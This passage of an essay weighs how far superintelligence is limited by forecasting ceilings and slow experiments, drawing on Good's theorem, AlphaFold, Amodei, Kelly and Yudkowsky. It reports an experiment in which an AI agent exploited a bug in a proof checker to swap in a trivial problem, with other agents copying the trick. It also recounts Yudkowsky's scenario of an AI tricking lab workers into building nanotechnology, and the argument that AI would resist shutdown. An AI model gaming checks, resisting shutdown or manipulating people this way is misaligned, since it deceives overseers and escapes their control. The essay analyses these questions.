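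Alexander is more convincing when he says that the limit on how well anyone can predict varies with the question. He suggests that someone who understood AI and economics well enough might know almost everything there is to know about whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. "Almost everything" seems too optimistic, since wars and elections could delay the change by years. But reasoning can reveal more about that question than about a football match, so a better reasoner should gain more from it. Even small gains could be valuable. Askwho Casts AI, a podcast that reads out his essays, summarises him as expecting improvements of perhaps 4 to 12 percentage points on prediction markets.

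### Scores that would reveal a ceiling

A contest shows which forecaster did better, but not how well anyone could have forecast. Two forecasters with the same evidence could tie because both reasoned perfectly or because both reasoned equally poorly. The human competition is also changing, because professionals now use AI for research. In one experiment with 991 people, an AI assistant made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. People and AI could therefore stay level for years while both improved a great deal.

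Disagreement can at least show that some error is avoidable. Suppose that two forecasters have exactly the same evidence and give an event probabilities $f_1$ and $f_2$. If the best possible forecast is $p$, their average reasoning error is

$$\frac{(f_1-p)^2+(f_2-p)^2}{2}\ge\frac{(f_1-f_2)^2}{4}$$

whatever $p$ is. If one says 60% and the other 80%, they have an average of at least 0.01 of reasoning error between them. The reverse does not hold, since two forecasters who agree may be making the same mistake.

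Combining forecasts gives a similar test. If a forecaster has got everything she can from the evidence, adding forecasts from others with the same evidence can't improve her average score. In the spring contest, the top bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The top bot therefore probably hadn't got everything it could from its evidence, although the other bots may also have found articles that it missed.

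To find how accurate forecasts from a given body of evidence can be, researchers would have to keep the evidence fixed and change only the forecaster. They could give each new generation of models the same news archive and ask about events after every model's knowledge cutoff. If scores kept improving, people who had done no better than the earlier models with that archive could not have been near the limit. If scores stopped improving while the models kept getting better at other difficult work, and adding to the archive still raised scores, that would be good evidence that forecasts from the original archive had reached their limit.

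Forecast-Dojo comes close to this design, except that its models have different knowledge cutoffs. Its best model did far better than its worst, which shows that the weaker models were well below the limit. It doesn't show how far the best model was from it.

The researchers would also need to repeat the test with forecasts made at different times before the event. The ceiling on accuracy should be lower for events further away, until even the best forecaster does no better than the base rate. In weather forecasting, this happens after about two weeks. For wars and elections, nobody has yet scored enough long-range forecasts to say whether it happens after one year or ten.

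## How a superintelligence could get the information it lacks

In nearly all of these tests, the forecasters could read about the world but could not experiment on it. A superintelligence could probably also question people, buy data, run simulations and pay laboratories to do experiments. It would then be limited by how much it could learn from each observation and how long each one took.

If the woman in the sealed room opened the door, she could learn within seconds who won yesterday's election. To forecast next month's election, she could commission a poll. But to find out whether a new drug prevents dementia, she might have to wait ten years, however clever she was.

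### What an observation is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected utility, which is the benefit of a choice averaged over its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Others had found similar results earlier, including the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson in 1931 (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

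One of Hosiasson's examples is a photographer who has to decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday. He can take his pictures only if the weather is fine. Hosiasson gave no figures, so suppose that he earns £100 if it is fine, loses £50 if it rains, and neither gains nor loses if he stays at home. If the chance of fine weather is 40%, going is worth

$$0.4\times100-0.6\times50=10$$

pounds on average, so he should go.

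Suppose he has a free weather forecast that is right 80% of the time on both fine and rainy days. If it predicts fine weather, the chance of a fine day rises to 73% and he should go. If it predicts rain, the chance falls to 14% and he should stay at home. This plan earns him £26 on average, so the forecast is worth £16 to him.

| How often the forecast is right | Average earnings | Value of the forecast |
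|---|---|---|
| 55% | £10 | £0 |
| 60% | £12 | £2 |
| 80% | £26 | £16 |
| 100% | £40 | £30 |

The 55% forecast does contain some information, but it is worthless to him because he should go whatever it predicts.

Good's theorem covers every decision of this kind. If $e_k$ are the possible results of an observation and $u(a)$ is the utility of choosing $a$, then

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid e_k]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

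The left side is what the reasoner can expect if she looks before choosing, and the right side is what she can expect if she doesn't. Looking can't make her worse off on average, because she could always ignore the result. The two sides are equal only if a single choice is best whatever she sees. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version of this result for an agent that makes a series of choices.

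The theorem has conditions, though, and the philosopher Schwarz calls its conclusion "clearly false" without them in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), one condition is that the reasoner's actions do not change the probabilities of the states she is uncertain about. This condition often fails when other people are involved. Suppose two people are about to trade a used car that neither has inspected. If the buyer hears that the seller just had a mechanic inspect it privately, she may suspect a fault and walk away, even if the mechanic found nothing wrong. For the same reason, a superintelligence reputed to know more than everyone else might have trouble finding people to trade with.

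### Choosing better experiments

Better reasoning can greatly reduce the number of observations a researcher needs. Suppose 1,024 theories are equally likely and exactly one is true. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 experiments on average, but a researcher who can always design an experiment that rules out half of the remaining theories, whatever the result, needs ten.

The second researcher gets one bit of information from each experiment, while the first gets only about 0.01 bits from testing a single theory out of 1,024. But if every experiment has two possible results, even a perfect reasoner can't get the average number of experiments below ten. To do better, she would need an instrument that distinguishes more than two results. One that distinguishes 1,024 might settle the question in a single measurement.

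The time experiments take matters as well as their number. In this idealised case, the researcher could number the theories in binary and run ten experiments at once, each to find one digit of the true theory's number. She would have her answer in the time one experiment takes. Such convenient experiments are rarely available, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

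Experiments can also answer questions that ordinary records can't, however many there are. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, hospital records may show that people who take it die more often, even if it saves lives. Giving the drug to patients chosen at random removes this problem. Genewein and colleagues mention a similar difficulty for AI systems, which may be unable to learn the effects of their own actions by watching others act.

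### Can simulation replace experiment?

People who think a superintelligence would need few experiments argue that physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind the whole of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. On this view, predicting how a new molecule behaves is like breaking a message encrypted with a short key, because we already have enough information but lack the computation.

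The computation can be enormous, because an exact description of $n$ particles that each have two possible states generally takes $2^n$ numbers. That is about $10^{15}$ numbers for 50 particles and about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even a small protein has thousands of electrons, so nobody will ever solve its equations exactly by brute force on an ordinary computer.

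Chemists therefore use approximations, and small errors in these can matter a great deal. How strongly two molecules tend to bind depends on

$$K=e^{G/RT}$$

where $G$ is the energy that binding makes available and $RT$ is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole at room temperature. An error of 5.7 kilojoules per mole in $G$ makes the predicted $K$ wrong by a factor of ten. The energy that keeps a typical protein folded is only about 20 to 60 kilojoules per mole, and it is a small difference between much larger effects that oppose each other. Researchers usually deal with this by comparing their models with measurements and adjusting them until they agree.

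Chemists can check a fast approximation against a more exact calculation on a small molecule, without any new measurement. This is a good reply to sceptics who conclude that simulation will always depend on experiment because only measuring the real system shows which approximation has failed. A superintelligence might find much better approximations and know more accurately when to trust them.

People also don't have to repeat calibration for every use. Engineers don't build a trial version of each bridge, because they know from earlier tests of steel and concrete how far to trust their calculations. Genewein and colleagues accept that simulation can save time, but they say experiments must run in real time when nobody can simulate the system precisely enough. Their examples are the weather, living organisms, economies and societies.

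### What AlphaFold learned from

Protein structure prediction is the best-known test of these arguments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and experiments in the 1960s showed that for many proteins the order of the amino acids is enough to determine the shape. A perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power could therefore have worked out many structures from physics. In practice, laboratories spent decades measuring them one at a time.

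In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, won a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. DeepMind later released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold learned to predict these structures from about 170,000 that laboratories had already measured, rather than working them out from the laws of physics alone. It also used large collections of related proteins from different species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so positions that tend to change together are probably close. The mutations that survived natural selection were in effect the results of a vast number of experiments, and biologists had already recorded many of them.

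Both sides can claim some support from this. AlphaFold made more than a thousand predictions for every measured structure it learned from, so good reasoning got far more out of the data than people had. But it needed the data, and its developers reported that accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. Physicists have also simulated the folding of a dozen or so small proteins, atom by atom, which shows that direct simulation can work in easy cases. However, they had partly fitted the simulated forces to earlier measurements.

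Most of the striking AI results of 2026 come from fields that need almost no new measurements. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow, faster ways to multiply matrices, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A computer can check much of this work, so a system can make many attempts and quickly learn which ones succeed. They also list a search for new uses for existing drugs, where the AI produces hypotheses that somebody must then test on cells and patients.

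This is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do with few measurements, since current systems may do best in mathematics and programming only because they are easiest to train there. But it suggests that rapid progress in those fields may not carry over to biology at the same speed.

### Building a new technology in one attempt

The strongest claims about simulation concern nanotechnology, here meaning molecule-sized machines that can build other things. Cells already contain such machines, including ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and assemble proteins. People disagree about whether a superintelligence could design new molecular machines that work the first time.

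Yudkowsky described a possible route in 2008. An AI would first learn to predict protein folding well enough to design proteins for particular jobs. It would then email DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes the molecules to order, and pay someone to mix the contents of the vials or trick them into doing it. The proteins would form a crude device that takes instructions, perhaps as sounds from a speaker. The AI would use this device to build a better one, and so on.

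AlphaFold has since brought the first step of this plan closer. But someone who knows a protein's shape may still not know what it will do in a beaker with many others, and critics expect the later steps to take a lot of trial and error, as the development of the transistor did. If a device needs 20 new parts and each has a 90% chance of working as designed, the whole device has only a 12% chance of working. A designer good enough to raise the chance for each part to 99% would raise the chance for the device to 82%.

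Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the AI needs only one design that works. It could choose parts that are unusually easy to predict, even if most molecules are not. It could also order many designs at once. If each of 1,000 designs has a 1% chance of working and their failures are unrelated, at least one is almost certain to succeed. But the failures may well be related. If all the designs rely on the same mistaken assumption about how proteins behave in water, all 1,000 could fail.

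We don't know which side is right, because nobody has tried anything like this with a mind much better than ours. But whether the AI would need more than one attempt seems less important than both sides tend to suggest. In 2008, some of the laboratories Yudkowsky had in mind advertised delivery within 72 hours. If each round of testing took three days, an AI could complete 100 rounds in 300 days. So even if the critics are right that it would need many experiments, it might still succeed within a year.

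Some experiments take far longer than three days. Researchers can't quickly find out whether a treatment adds 20 years to people's lives unless they discover an early measurement that reliably predicts the result.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that we think about such limits in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. Similarly, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots helps little once it has run out of planes.

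He lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the complexity of chaotic or otherwise unpredictable systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He largely agrees with the sceptics about forecasting, since he expects powerful AI to predict a chaotic system "only marginally further ahead" than people and computers can today.

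He is much more optimistic about science. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks such a system might help defeat most diseases within five to ten years. It would design and direct experiments as well as analyse data, so he rejects the common objection that AI can't produce more or better data.

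Amodei mainly argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, produce more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as better microscopes or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He points out that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill. He also notes that many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

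The CRISPR example is less clear than he suggests. In the 1980s, biologists had noticed only strange repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. They did not know that these were part of an immune system until the 2000s, when researchers found that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA. Seeing the match required the genetic sequences of those viruses, and few were available in the 1980s. A superintelligence could probably have shortened the delay, but some of it came from missing evidence.

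Suppose that a discovery takes ten years, six of which researchers spend waiting for experiments. If they could do all their thinking instantly, the discovery would still take six years. To make it in one year, a tenfold speed-up, they would need fewer experiments or quicker ones. Amodei expects AI to help with both, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. More researchers could also work on many discoveries in parallel, which would raise the number made each year even if none came sooner.

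### Thoughts without results

Kevin Kelly, a writer and founding editor of *Wired* magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In an essay on his blog, The Technium, he argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" without a particle collider, and that a mind that never experiments can have "thoughts but not results". He also says that no AI could read about all past nuclear experiments and then work out a practical fusion reactor in a day.

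Kelly seems right about fusion in a day, but "nothing new" goes too far, because Einstein found a new theory of gravity largely by thinking about measurements other people had already made. Amodei also uses the example of particle physics and reaches a more careful conclusion. He says today's physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and it isn't clear superintelligent ones would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

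Kelly (2017) later listed five assumptions behind the fear that a superhuman AI will arrive soon, including that intelligence can expand without limit and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He said there was no evidence for any of them, though they might turn out to be true. His position implies that a superintelligence would learn at about the speed of its experiments, which in biology often take months or years. It leaves open how many of those experiments a better mind could avoid.

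Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are at the other extreme. They state their main conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that some questions about the future are much easier than others, and they don't claim that a superintelligence could foresee everything. Yudkowsky has often compared the situation to playing a strong chess program, where you can predict that you will lose even though you can't predict the program's moves. They think a superintelligence would find ways to learn from the world much faster than human institutions do.

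People who share their outlook object that Amodei is too quick to treat today's bottlenecks as fixed. They argue that if machines could put more thought into avoiding a slow experiment than humanity has ever put into any subject, it is hard to be confident that they would fail. This is a fair point about bottlenecks that come from our methods or institutions, but it is less persuasive when the question is what happens to a human body over 20 years. Amodei also expects intelligence to overcome most of the obstacles eventually, so they disagree mainly about how long this would take.

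Genewein and colleagues take a position between these. They think AI is unlikely to stop improving near the human level, though imprecise measurements would still limit its forecasts. They cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their traditional rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI systems could do the research, a company could start 20 times as many of them within hours or weeks. They add that this would provide only more thinking, since the new researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

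They also describe a possible "embodied bottleneck", in which an AI might propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms very quickly but have to confirm them at the speed of chemical reactions and living things. If this is a serious obstacle, AI's own improvement might be limited "to the rate of empirical science rather than the rate of computational scaling".

This fits awkwardly with the authors' own definition of superintelligence, which is a system that could outdo tens of thousands of experts working on a problem for ten years, in perhaps a tenth of the time. That seems possible for mathematics. But if a problem depends on a ten-year medical trial, the system would have to find a substitute for the trial, and the authors admit that their list of limits doesn't show which such achievements are possible.

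These writers all agree that a superintelligence would have to get some of its information from the world. Even Yudkowsky's plan for nanotechnology involves a laboratory and somebody to mix the vials. The writers disagree about how much information a superintelligence would need and how quickly it could get it.

The same limit on speed applies to learning to forecast. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes research on which professions produce real experts. Weather forecasters and chess players do well, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers do badly. One important reason is that weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts may never find out. An AI can practise on past events, but it will have to wait ten years to learn how good its ten-year forecasts of a changing world are.

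### Limited foresight does not make a system weak or safe

A system that can't see far ahead isn't necessarily weak. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites poker and warfare as activities in which the outcome is very uncertain but skill still matters, because the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. Suppose a gambler wins 55% of her bets, all for the same stake. She can't confidently predict whether she will win the next one, but she has a more than 99.9% chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets. A superintelligence with a small advantage in many separate decisions could become very powerful in the same way.

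It would be equally wrong to conclude that such a system must be safe. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) comes close to this conclusion in responding to a well-known argument that an AI with almost any goal would try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve the goal. Heylighen replies that the real world offers far too many possible actions and consequences for any computer to evaluate. He concludes that a system pursuing a goal without learned human values to guide it could never do the necessary calculation, so the dangerous scenario can't arise.

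But an agent can see that money and allies are useful without evaluating every possible future. People can't evaluate them all either, and many still seek power, often successfully. Heylighen also argues that language models have no drive to survive or dominate. If true, this would be a much better reason to feel safe, but it has nothing to do with how well they can predict.

AI systems have already caused trouble without any remarkable foresight. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems became too hard, one agent found a bug in the program that checked the proofs, which let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some protested and tried to warn the organisers. The agents discovered and spread the trick by trying things, seeing what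 worked and telling one another.

Poor foresight can be dangerous. A system that could design a new organism but not predict how it would spread might do enormous harm by accident. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's essay on the risks of powerful AI, repeats word for word the definition from his earlier essay on its benefits. The AI he worries about is therefore the same one he expects to be little better than us at predicting chaotic systems.
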